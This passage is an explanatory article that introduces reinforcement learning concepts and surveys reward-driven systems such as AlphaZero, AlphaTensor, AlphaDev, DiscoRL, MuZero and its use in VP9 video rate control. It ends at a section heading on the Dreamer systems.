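# Where reward maximisation succeeds in learned discovery and control systems

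## What does it mean to learn by maximising reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Over many trials, it comes to favour the actions that led to high rewards. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind, a program instead learns from examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward-driven learning by the learner's need to discover good actions by trying them and by the possibility that an action's consequences may arrive long after it. Engineers have used the method to find faster algorithms, prove theorems, steer fusion plasmas and fly racing drones.

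### States, actions and rewards

A small maze from the textbook illustrates the vocabulary. It has 47 open squares, including a start and a goal. The *state* is whatever information the learner has about its surroundings, which here is the square it occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the learner where it was. The *reward* is the number the learner receives after each move, 1 for entering the goal and 0 for anything else.

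A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. For the maze, a table with one arrow per square would be enough. In most systems relevant here, the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the state and often outputs a probability for each possible action.

The designer expresses the goal through the reward, and has to be careful to express only the goal. A chess program should get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between. Sutton and Barto warn against adding a bonus for capturing pieces, since the program might then learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They also state the assumption on which the field rests, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some such number. (A stronger claim, that reward is enough to produce intelligence, grew out of it.)

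### The return

The learner tries to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, r₂ is the reward after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 now, while another gives 0 now and 2 one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.4, it is worth only 0.8, so taking the immediate reward is better. The options tie at γ = 0.5. The designer's choice of γ can therefore change which behaviour is best even when the rewards stay the same.

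Discounting can also make a learner favour shorter routes. Without it, every route through the maze that reaches the goal earns a return of 1, so the learner has no reason to prefer the shortest route, which takes 14 moves, to one that takes 1,700. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the textbook, the 14-move route earns 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, and a route of 100 moves earns less than 0.01. A penalty of 1 for every move until the learner gets out would have a similar effect. In tasks that never end, discounting also keeps the total finite. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 20.

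Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor γ of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. A controller that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 therefore has a horizon of about two seconds, and rewards much later than that count for little.

### Learning from trials

A *value function* estimates the return the learner can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. In the maze, under the best policy, a square next to the goal has a value of 1, the square behind it 0.95, and the one behind that about 0.90. The task supplies the rewards, but the learner has to work out the values. Once it has them, it can solve the maze by always stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

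One common way to estimate values is to correct them after every move. If a move leads from state s to state s′ with reward r, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a small step size. The old estimate shifts a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. This works because the return has the same structure: the return from here equals the next reward plus γ times the return from there. Information about the goal then spreads backwards, one square at a time, from the goal towards the start.

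The learner still has to try moves other than the one that currently looks best, or it might never find a better one, so the maze program moved at random one time in ten. Large problems also need more than a table. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and no program will visit more than a small fraction of them. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used a neural network to store the value function for backgammon, which let the program apply what it had learned to similar positions it had never encountered. Sutton and Barto report that it eventually played better than the best human players.

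Comparing the values of four moves is trivial. Comparing every possible setting of a motor, which can take any value in a range, is a search problem in itself. *Policy-gradient* methods avoid it by adjusting the policy directly. The program runs its current policy, which picks actions partly at random, and records each action and the return that followed. It then changes the network's parameters θ slightly, so that each action taken becomes more or less probable according to that return:

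θ ← θ + α·G·∇ ln π(a|s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable in state s, and α is another step size. Actions followed by a large return get a large increase in probability. Since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, the other actions gradually become less probable.

The trouble is noise. The return of a whole run depends on hundreds of actions and often on luck, so a good action in an unlucky run gets the wrong push, and learning can be very slow. The usual remedy is an *actor–critic* pair. One network, the actor, is the policy. The other, the critic, is a value function, and its estimates give the program something to compare each result with. After every action the program computes

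δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

which is the correction from the value-learning rule above. Say the critic's estimate was 0.40 before a move and 0.50 after it, with no reward on the way. At γ = 0.95, δ is 0.475 − 0.40 = 0.075. The move turned out slightly better than expected, so the actor becomes a little more likely to repeat it and the critic's estimate for the old state goes up. A negative δ has the opposite effect.

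With a critic, the program can learn from each step without waiting for the run to end. This introduces some bias, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates even early in training, when they are poor. Sutton and Barto consider this trade-off often worthwhile. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

### What a model adds

The methods described so far don't require the learner to predict anything. The maze learner finds out what "left" does by going left. A *model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the next reward. It doesn't have to list every possible outcome with its probability. For example, a program that simulates rolling a dozen dice is a good model of their sum, and it is much easier to write than the full table of odds.

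Models come in three forms, and they go wrong in different ways.

- **Exact rules.** In chess or Go the rules fix the result of every move, so the model is never wrong about what a move does to the board. Murphy gives AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, as an example of a system that starts from a known model.
- **A hand-built simulator.** Engineers write down the physics of a robot or a reactor as best they can. The result is approximate, and it is least reliable where the physics is poorly understood or too expensive to compute.
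- **A learned model.** A neural network trains on recorded experience to predict what follows an action; many researchers call this a *world model*. AlphaZero's successor MuZero works this way. Such a model is only as good as its data, and Murphy points out that a policy may lead it into states for which there are no data, where its predictions can be badly wrong and the policy then learns the wrong thing.

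A model is useful mainly because it saves real trials. Sutton and Barto measured this in the maze. Their program recorded the outcome of every move and, between real moves, replayed remembered ones, applying the same learning rule to them as to real experience. It needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance without replay, about five runs with five replayed moves per real move, and three runs with fifty. Halfway through the second run, the learner without replay had a useful policy only for the square beside the goal, while the learner with fifty replays per real move had learned moves for a large part of the maze.

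The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using a model. The maze is tiny and its moves always have the same result, so a record of past moves is an exact model of every move in the record. The learner without replay was also a weak baseline, because its rule passed information back only one square at a time. According to the textbook, a rule spanning several steps would have done better. There is good evidence that a model can reduce the number of trials needed, but the eightfold reduction is specific to this maze.

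### Planning while acting and practising beforehand

A program can plan with a model in two ways. In decision-time planning, it uses the model while acting. It looks ahead from its current state, compares possible futures, takes the best first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. Tree search, which explores many branching sequences of moves, is one way to do this. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero among the notable examples of decision-time planning. In background planning, the program uses the model to generate imaginary experience, which it uses to improve a policy that will later act without looking ahead. The replayed moves in the maze are a simple case of this.

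Whether to plan while acting or train a policy in advance depends largely on how much time the system has to respond. A chess program may have seconds or minutes to search for each move, but a controller that must respond at once is better off with a trained policy. Murphy describes another advantage of planning while acting, which is that a model trained without any reward can later be used with whatever reward the designer picks, whereas a trained policy is tied to the reward it was trained on. Many systems combine planning with a trained policy.

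Researchers call an algorithm *model-free* if it learns from the states and rewards it receives, without using predictions. The term becomes ambiguous when the algorithm runs inside a simulator, as it very often does, because a simulator is a model. Murphy illustrates how much data model-free methods need with OpenAI's controller for a robot hand, which needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. Yet Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy, and training in a simulator fits that definition. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-based methods into those that learn their model and those that start with a known one, which does not settle whether training in a simulator is model-free.

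The disagreement is about labels. The hand learned with a model-free algorithm, but its hundred years of practice took place in a manually built simulator, and the system depended on that simulator being good enough. The source of the trials usually matters more than the algorithm's label for judging why something worked. By that measure, training a model-free algorithm in a simulator counts as practising beforehand.

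Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, quotes Barto on two practical reasons to practise in simulation: simulations run much faster than physical experience, and a robot that learns by trial and error can fall and damage itself.

Three more terms concern the same problem of getting experience safely and cheaply. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from recorded data alone, so the learner cannot check what an untried action would have done. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the simulator in which a controller trained and the real machine it must run. *Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction or mass, during training so that the controller tolerates errors in them.

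Almost any task with actions and a score can be described as reward maximisation, from solving a maze to running a power station, but that does not mean a program can learn to do it. For which tasks has reward maximisation worked, why did it work there, and where does it fit badly?

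## How has reward-driven search found new algorithms and mathematical objects?

Reward maximisation has had some of its clearest successes on problems where a computer can compute the exact effect of each action and check the result without human help. Board games have this property, and so do some problems in mathematics and programming once someone has recast them as games. Several of the systems below were developed directly from AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi.

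### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero was given only the rules of a game and started from random play. It improved by alternating between search and training (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

A single neural network is both the policy and the value function. Given a position, it outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end.

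Before each move, the program searches. It uses the rules to work out where possible moves lead, and builds up a tree of the positions it has examined. Each pass through the tree ends at a position that is new to it. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its record of every move along the way. At each fork it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

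where Q(a) is the average value found so far behind move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves at that fork, and c is a constant. This is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*.

Suppose there are two moves and c = 1. The search has tried move A 90 times, with an average value of 0.5, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Move A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.57, and move B scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.76. The next pass therefore tries B, which has a slightly lower average but has been tried far less often. If B keeps returning low values, its score falls and the search goes back to A.

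When the search ends, the share of visits each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π(a). The program picks its move from these, does the same for the other side, and carries on to the end of the game. The rules then give the outcome z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the value estimate towards what actually happened. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's.

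The loop works because the search usually selects better moves than the network would alone. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and 60% of the search's visits went to it, training raises that probability. The next search then starts with better proposals and value estimates, so the same amount of searching finds better moves.

AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after about four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. The fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was evidently good at choosing which moves to examine. But the two programs ran on very different hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the margin came from learning.

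AlphaZero learned all three games with the same algorithm but trained a separate network for each. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. For a new problem, AlphaZero needs exact rules and a way to score a finished game, and it must train from scratch.

### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, in graphics, weather simulation and neural networks, so a faster method is worth a lot. For two 2×2 matrices, with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ numbered row by row, the school method gives

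- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The answers are then c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. We can check c₂ by expanding m₃ + m₅ = a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The a₁b₄ terms cancel, leaving a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

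Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worth using when the matrix entries are single numbers. But each entry can itself be a large block of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. Applying the method to blocks, and then to the blocks inside those, reduces the work for N×N matrices from about N³ to about N^2.81. For 4×4 matrices, applying it at two levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

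Finding such schemes is hard, and nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications even for 3×3 matrices. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a one-player game and built AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, to play it.

The position in this game is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. It has one entry for every combination of an a, a b and a c. The entry is 1 if the product of that a and b is a term in that c, and 0 otherwise. The 2×2 problem gives a 4×4×4 array with eight ones.

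Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of coefficients, u, v and w. The list u determines which a's to add together, v does the same for the b's, and w determines which answers receive the product. The program then subtracts u_i · v_j · w_k from each entry (i, j, k) of the array. (The array of these products is called a rank-one tensor.) Once every entry is zero, the moves add up to the original array, so the method is correct for all matrices of that size.

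With the school method, each move clears a single 1, so the game takes eight moves. In Strassen's method, the product m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) is used in both c₂ and c₄. As an opening move, it clears one entry but makes three zero entries non-zero, which raises the number left to clear from eight to ten. Later moves clear them. A player who always cleared as many entries as possible at each step would never open this way, so it helps to have a value function that estimates how many moves remain.

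Each move earns a reward of −1, so the school method has a return of −8 and Strassen's method has a return of −7. If the player reaches the move limit with numbers still on the board, it receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of moves needed to finish, so it never gains by using up its moves without finishing.

In this game, a computer works out the result of each move by subtraction, which it does without error. The score of a finished game equals the number of multiplications, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is good.

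The search is difficult because the interesting cases have more than a trillion possible moves at each step, compared with a few hundred in Go. AlphaTensor's network therefore generates a sample of promising moves instead of assigning a probability to every one. Fawzi and colleagues also restricted the coefficients to a few whole numbers, such as those from −2 to 2, and accepted that this might exclude some good algorithms.

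AlphaTensor added a good deal to the plain AlphaZero recipe. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but building one from known pieces is trivial, so the researchers generated 5 million random tensors with known decompositions and trained the network to imitate them. Training on these *synthetic demonstrations* and the real problem together worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tensors did not look much like the real one.

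AlphaTensor also used the problem's symmetries. The same matrix multiplication can be written in different coordinates, which changes the array but not the minimum number of moves. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 such versions in parallel. It needed a short solution in only one of them, because a simple calculation converts that solution back to the original coordinates.

Fawzi and colleagues also changed the search to judge a position by the better outcomes in its predicted range instead of by the average, as they explain in the paper's supplement. Such optimism would lose games in a tournament, but it suits discovery, where a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time if the next one sets a record.

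| Problem | School method | Best known before | AlphaTensor (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 by 2×2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4×4 by 4×4, ordinary arithmetic | 64 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 by 4×4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 4×5 by 5×5, ordinary arithmetic | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The 47-multiplication result was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting for half a century. It holds only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their 47-multiplication methods to ordinary arithmetic by changing signs, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs would work. The 4×5 by 5×5 result also holds in ordinary arithmetic. Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 larger matrix sizes by combining AlphaTensor's methods for small matrices. Other methods have since beaten some of these results.

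AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 non-equivalent ways to multiply 4×4 matrices in 49 multiplications. Mathematicians had previously known only the one built from Strassen's algorithm. In a related problem, which involves a matrix with a particular kind of symmetry, the researchers noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for small sizes. They extended the pattern into a method for every size and proved that it works. The method uses about half as many multiplications as the previous best.

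#### A reward for measured speed

A method with fewer multiplications is not always faster, because chips also spend time on additions and on moving data. In a second experiment, Fawzi and colleagues kept the same game but added a reward at the end, equal to minus the measured running time multiplied by a constant. They timed each correct method on matrices of size 8,192, using either an Nvidia graphics processor or one of Google's AI chips.

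AlphaTensor's chip-tuned methods for multiplying matrices were 10–20% faster than the ones in common use on the same hardware, according to *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022). They used more additions than Strassen's method, but the software could merge those additions efficiently. A method tuned for one of the two chips did less well on the other.

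This reward is a measurement with some noise, taken on a particular chip running particular software. The guarantee of correctness still holds, because timing happens only after the array has reached zero.

### AlphaDev and sorting

DeepMind's next system, AlphaDev, wrote short computer programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied it to routines that sort a few numbers. Programmers had spent decades improving these routines, which programs that sort long lists call repeatedly.

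The moves are assembly instructions, the simple commands that a processor carries out, such as "copy this value there" or "compare these two values". Each move adds one instruction to the end of the program. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on a set of test inputs. The processor's behaviour serves as the model, because running an instruction shows what it does.

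The reward has two parts, correctness and speed. For correctness, the system runs the program on test inputs and compares the output with the right answer. With only three numbers to sort, it can test every possible ordering, so the check is complete. For speed, it either counts the instructions or measures the running time. A single wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise good program.

AlphaDev's programs for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers had 17, 28 and 42 instructions, against 18, 28 and 46 for the best human versions. Mankowitz and colleagues searched roughly 10³² possible programs, using shortcuts, and established that no program for sorting three numbers can have fewer than 17 instructions.

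One of AlphaDev's improvements was to leave out an unnecessary instruction when sorting three numbers, A, B and C. A standard routine has a step that computes the smallest of all three, but an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough.

Routines that accept a varying number of inputs have to branch, meaning they do different things in different cases. For these routines, program length is a poor guide to speed. AlphaDev's programs were 36–45% shorter than the human ones when the reward was length, but only 4–6% faster when the reward was measured time. Timing is noisy, so the final comparison used the fifth percentile of measurements from 100 machines. To save time during the search, a second value function predicted a program's speed, and the system timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

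The sorting routines for three, four and five numbers are now in the LLVM project's standard C++ library, which millions of programmers use. Mankowitz and colleagues measured speed improvements of up to 70% for lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

AlphaDev's developers also tested how much the learning mattered by replacing it with a strong conventional method that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the ones that help. Starting from nothing, the random method failed to find the best programs, even though it examined up to 31 trillion candidates and AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length routines and used less computation. AlphaDev kept a clear advantage only on the branching routines. Learning therefore helped when there was no good starting program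 or when the obvious proxy for speed was misleading, but the results that went into the library could have been found without it.

AlphaDev also produced a routine for reading a compressed number format that ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values. The routine's correctness score came from 80 test inputs chosen to cover common uses. This is weaker evidence than testing every ordering of three numbers, because a program could pass all 80 tests and still fail on an unusual input.

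### DiscoRL and the search for a learning rule

Researchers wrote the rule that these systems use to turn experience into changes to a network, as in the value-learning and policy-gradient formulas described earlier. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a system at Google DeepMind that learned its own rule.

A second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes the place of a formula. It takes as input what an agent (a program learning to play some game) did, what reward followed and what the agent had predicted. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have had. The agent's own network shifts towards these targets. The meta-network is random at first, so its targets are useless.

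To improve it, the system trains a large population of agents, each in its own game and all following the same meta-network. Write φ for the meta-network's parameters, θ′ for an agent's parameters after it has followed the advice, and J for the return the agent then earns. The *meta-gradient* is

dJ/dφ = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dφ)

The first factor measures how a change in the agent would have affected its return, and the second measures how a slightly different output from the meta-network would have changed the agent. Combining the two across the population shows which way to adjust φ. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. The agents act without planning, and the method uses nothing like AlphaZero's tree search.

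Some of the agents' predictions had no assigned meaning, and the meta-network could use them in any way. These predictions came to contain information about events, such as large rewards, some time before they happened.

The first rule, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari video games. It scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier rules designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, and researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Tests on other games are more informative, because the rule was developed on these ones. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on two collections of games it had not been trained on, then added those to the training set to produce a stronger rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three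 more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods across the benchmarks.

A much smaller outside test was less favourable to Disco103. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a human-designed method best known for learning Atari games, on six tasks. Disco103 had the higher average on two tasks and DQN on four. On the Atari game Qbert, Disco103 averaged 874 and DQN 409, while on a simulated moon landing Disco103 averaged 94 and DQN 188. The agents were small, had only 4 million steps to learn and received lists of numbers instead of images, so the test does not contradict the original results. It does suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions similar to those in which it developed.

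Gaspard also ran a small, similar discovery process, using 16 randomly generated games instead of human-designed ones. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on most. Meta-gradients can evidently improve a rule with modest compute, but making one that competes with the best human designs took far more. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 chip cores running for 60 hours.

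DiscoRL used the games' own software as its model and the games' own points as its score, both of which are exact. But the researchers wanted a rule that works on new problems, and a high score on the training games was only a proxy for that. They could judge this only by testing the rule on such problems.

People also limited the search by deciding what the meta-network would see and output, which rules out very different learning methods. Meta-gradients make small improvements, so they are unlikely to find a wholly new idea. The process takes the reward as given, so a better learning rule does not correct a wrong reward.

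### Fano 4-folds

Two 2026 studies apply reward-driven search to pure mathematics and particle physics, and both report baselines that help show what the learning added.

Algebraic geometers study shapes defined by polynomial equations and hope to build a classification from basic types that include Fano varieties. Each dimension has finitely many families of Fano varieties with only mild ("terminal") irregularities, so a complete list is possible in principle. *Terminal Fano 4-fold Hypersurfaces via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Truter, 2026) searches for four-dimensional examples that six whole numbers can describe. The numbers (1, 1, 5, 25, 37, 68) give one such family. Its degree, a measure of complexity, is their sum minus 1, or 136.

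An exhaustive search had already covered every degree up to 200. Higher degrees have too many candidates to check them all, but the successful ones tend to lie near each other. Truter therefore started from 11,617 known families and searched outwards. Each step changes one of the six numbers by 1, and the model consists only of this arithmetic.

The study compared two ways of deciding where to search next. The fixed rule gives a point top priority if it is a success, and otherwise half the priority of the point before it. The learned rule uses a neural network with only 40 hidden units to estimate the value of each point. The network receives a reward of 1 for a success and a penalty that grows the longer it goes without a success. Each search ran for 10 million steps, which took a few hours at most on a laptop.

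The fixed rule found about 114,000 families, more than the learned search's average of 82,000, but the learned search found families that the fixed rule did not. Truter counted a family as hard to reach if its degree was above 200 and it was at least ten steps from the nearest other family recorded in the same search. The learned search found an average of 79 of these per run, and the fixed rule found none. With the network removed and the random exploration kept, the average was 1.4, so randomness alone does not explain the difference.

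That measure favours the learned search, though, because a search that finds fewer families tends to leave bigger gaps between them. Some of the 79 may look isolated only because the learned search missed their neighbours. The number of new families is a more reliable measure. Together, the two methods found 46,992 above degree 200, about 5,600 more than the fixed rule found alone, although that took five extra runs. A simpler search that gave every point equal priority also found at least one of the isolated examples in about 1 million steps, after the fixed rule had missed it in 10 million.

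The full test for mild irregularities is slow, so the program used a quicker, less exact test to score candidates during the search. Every true example passes the quick test, but so do a few false ones. Truter then ran the full test on all 122,063 candidates, and the published list excludes the 83 that failed.

### Neutrino models

The physics study has a less exact score. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles, predicts that neutrinos have no mass, but experiments show that they do. To account for this, physicists have proposed many extensions to the model that add new particles and symmetries. In *CDRL*, Jha, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) searched for such extensions in a space of more than 10²⁶ possibilities.

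The program builds a theory one choice at a time, such as a particle's charge under a new symmetry. An AlphaZero-style network and tree search guide the choices, using the exact rules for assembling a theory as the model. When the theory is complete, standard physics software calculates the neutrino masses it implies and fits it to experimental data. The reward is higher for a closer fit and for fewer adjustable parameters, since a theory with enough parameters can fit almost anything.

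The new feature was a way to learn from failure that does not depend on reward. A low reward makes the program less likely to repeat its choices but doesn't show which one was at fault. Sometimes the software can identify the cause, for instance that a certain combination of particle properties fails whatever the charges are. The program converts this explanation, called a *certificate*, into a logical rule and never tries that combination again. Other certificates identify duplicates. Charges of 2, 4 and 6 in a symmetry that repeats every six units describe the same physics as charges of 1, 2 and 3 in one that repeats every three, so the program doesn't need to test both.

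The table gives results for one of the three groups of theories searched. A valid theory passes basic structural checks, and a good one also fits the data closely with at most seven parameters.

| Method | Valid theories | Good theories |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.1% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.3, prompted with a few examples | 0.2% | 0.00% |
| AMBer, an earlier reinforcement learning system | 13.8% | 0.03% |
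| Network and tree search without certificates | 16.2% | 0.03% |
| Full system | 26.9% | 0.19% |

The full system found 2,343 good theories after evaluating 1 million candidates, while AMBer found 1,394 after evaluating 4 million. Evaluation takes up about 98% of the running time, so the full system saves substantial time. Most of this improvement came from the certificates. AlphaZero-style search by itself was no better than AMBer at finding good theories. The certificates were not enough on their own either, since the rate of good theories fell to almost zero when Jha and colleagues removed either the network or the tree search.

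The software can score any candidate theory without a physicist's help, but the score is a numerical fit to measurements, and people chose the cut-offs for a good theory. The calculation also assumes that certain background fields in the theory can settle into the required pattern, and showing that they can is a difficult problem of its own. A high score identifies a theory that agrees with the neutrino data and is simple enough to be worth a physicist's time. Further experiments are needed to test whether the theory is true, whereas a finished game of AlphaTensor is itself proof that a multiplication method works.

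## What can a system do when it must learn the rules itself?

AlphaZero and AlphaTensor could search ahead because a computer could use known rules to work out the exact result of every move. Such rules are rarely available outside games and mathematics. A system can instead learn a model from its own trials or from recordings, and use that model to plan or practise.

### MuZero

MuZero runs a tree search like AlphaZero's on a model it has learned. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three neural networks that make up MuZero, and DeepMind (2020) announced the version published in *Nature*.

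- The network h turns what the program has observed, such as the board or the latest screens, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*: s₀ = h(observations).
- The network g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: r₁, s₁ = g(s₀, a₁).
- The network f takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value: p₀, v₀ = f(s₀).

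To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, and uses f at each hidden state. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game instead of g.

For training, the program takes a stretch of a stored game. It encodes the real observation at the start, feeds in the five actions it actually took next, and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss is

Σ [ ℓʳ(u_k, r_k) + ℓᵛ(z_k, v_k) + ℓᵖ(π_k, p_k) ] + c·‖θ‖²

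where the sum runs from the starting point to the fifth step (k = 0 to 5). The first term measures the gap between the real reward u and the predicted reward r. The other terms do the same jobs as in AlphaZero's loss, for the value v, the action probabilities p and the weights θ. In board games, z is the final result. Atari games are long and award points along the way, so there z is the discounted points from the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after.

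This loss doesn't compare the hidden state with the real board or screen. If two Atari screens differ only in their background scenery, they have the same future rewards and the same best action, so h can give both the same hidden state. Earlier models often tried to predict every pixel, which used capacity on details that didn't affect the choice of action, and they scored well below model-free methods on Atari. MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and action probabilities correctly, because the search uses nothing else. However, such a model suits only the reward it was trained on.

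MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its Go model still worked well in ten-second searches, which were about a hundred times as long as those in training.

MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester. The previous best method, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, or roughly ten years of play. A second version, which re-ran the search on games it had already played using the latest networks, scored 731% after 200 million frames. The best model-free method scored 431% with the same amount of data.

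In Atari, the model seems to have helped more in training than in play. Longer searches improved play only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 simulated futures per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go. The policy network also played well without search. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard model-free rule, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

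MuZero still depended on exact rules, because the games ran on ordinary software that returned an accurate observation and reward after every action, as often as training required. Its dynamics function, g, predicts a single outcome for each action, so the published method does not handle chance events such as dice rolls. It also does not directly address games with hidden cards, such as poker.

### A bitrate limit as a reward

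*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) also applied MuZero to video compression, using libvpx, open-source software that encodes video in the VP9 format. For each frame, the encoder needs a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely to store the picture. A lower number gives better quality but uses more data. The goal is to get the best quality without exceeding a target bitrate, the amount of data per second of video. The choice for one frame can affect others because the encoder builds many frames from earlier reference frames, and no explicit equation describes the result.

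The limit is awkward to express as a reward. One could subtract a penalty for going over the target, but the right size of penalty differs between videos and between targets. Mandhane and colleagues tried this and found it hard to tune, with poor results. Instead, they made the program compete with its own past. For each combination of video and target, it keeps a running average of the quality and of the overshoot, which is the amount by which the video exceeded its target. Each new attempt then earns a return of +1 or −1:

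- If both the attempt and the average are within the target, the return is +1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse.
- Otherwise, the return is +1 for a smaller overshoot than the average and −1 for a larger one.

Suppose past attempts at a clip met the target with an average quality of 38 decibels. An attempt that reaches 39 but goes over the target gets −1, while one that reaches 38.2 within the target gets +1 and raises the average that the next attempt has to beat.

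On 3,062 five-second YouTube clips, the system needed 4.72% less data on average than libvpx's own controller for the same quality. A variant also rewarded for saving data needed 6.28% less. libvpx went over the data limit in 64% of cases, compared with 20% and 16% for the two MuZero versions.

The size of the saving depends on the measure of quality. The reward used a simple measure based on the error in each pixel. Under VMAF, a measure designed to match what viewers perceive, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%.

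An encoder has to choose settings quickly, so the finished system uses only the policy network. It searched only during training, simulating 200 futures per frame. The policy still learned to plan ahead. In one clip with a scene change near the end, the policy saved some of its data budget for the last frames, while libvpx ran out and encoded them badly.

### The Dreamer systems

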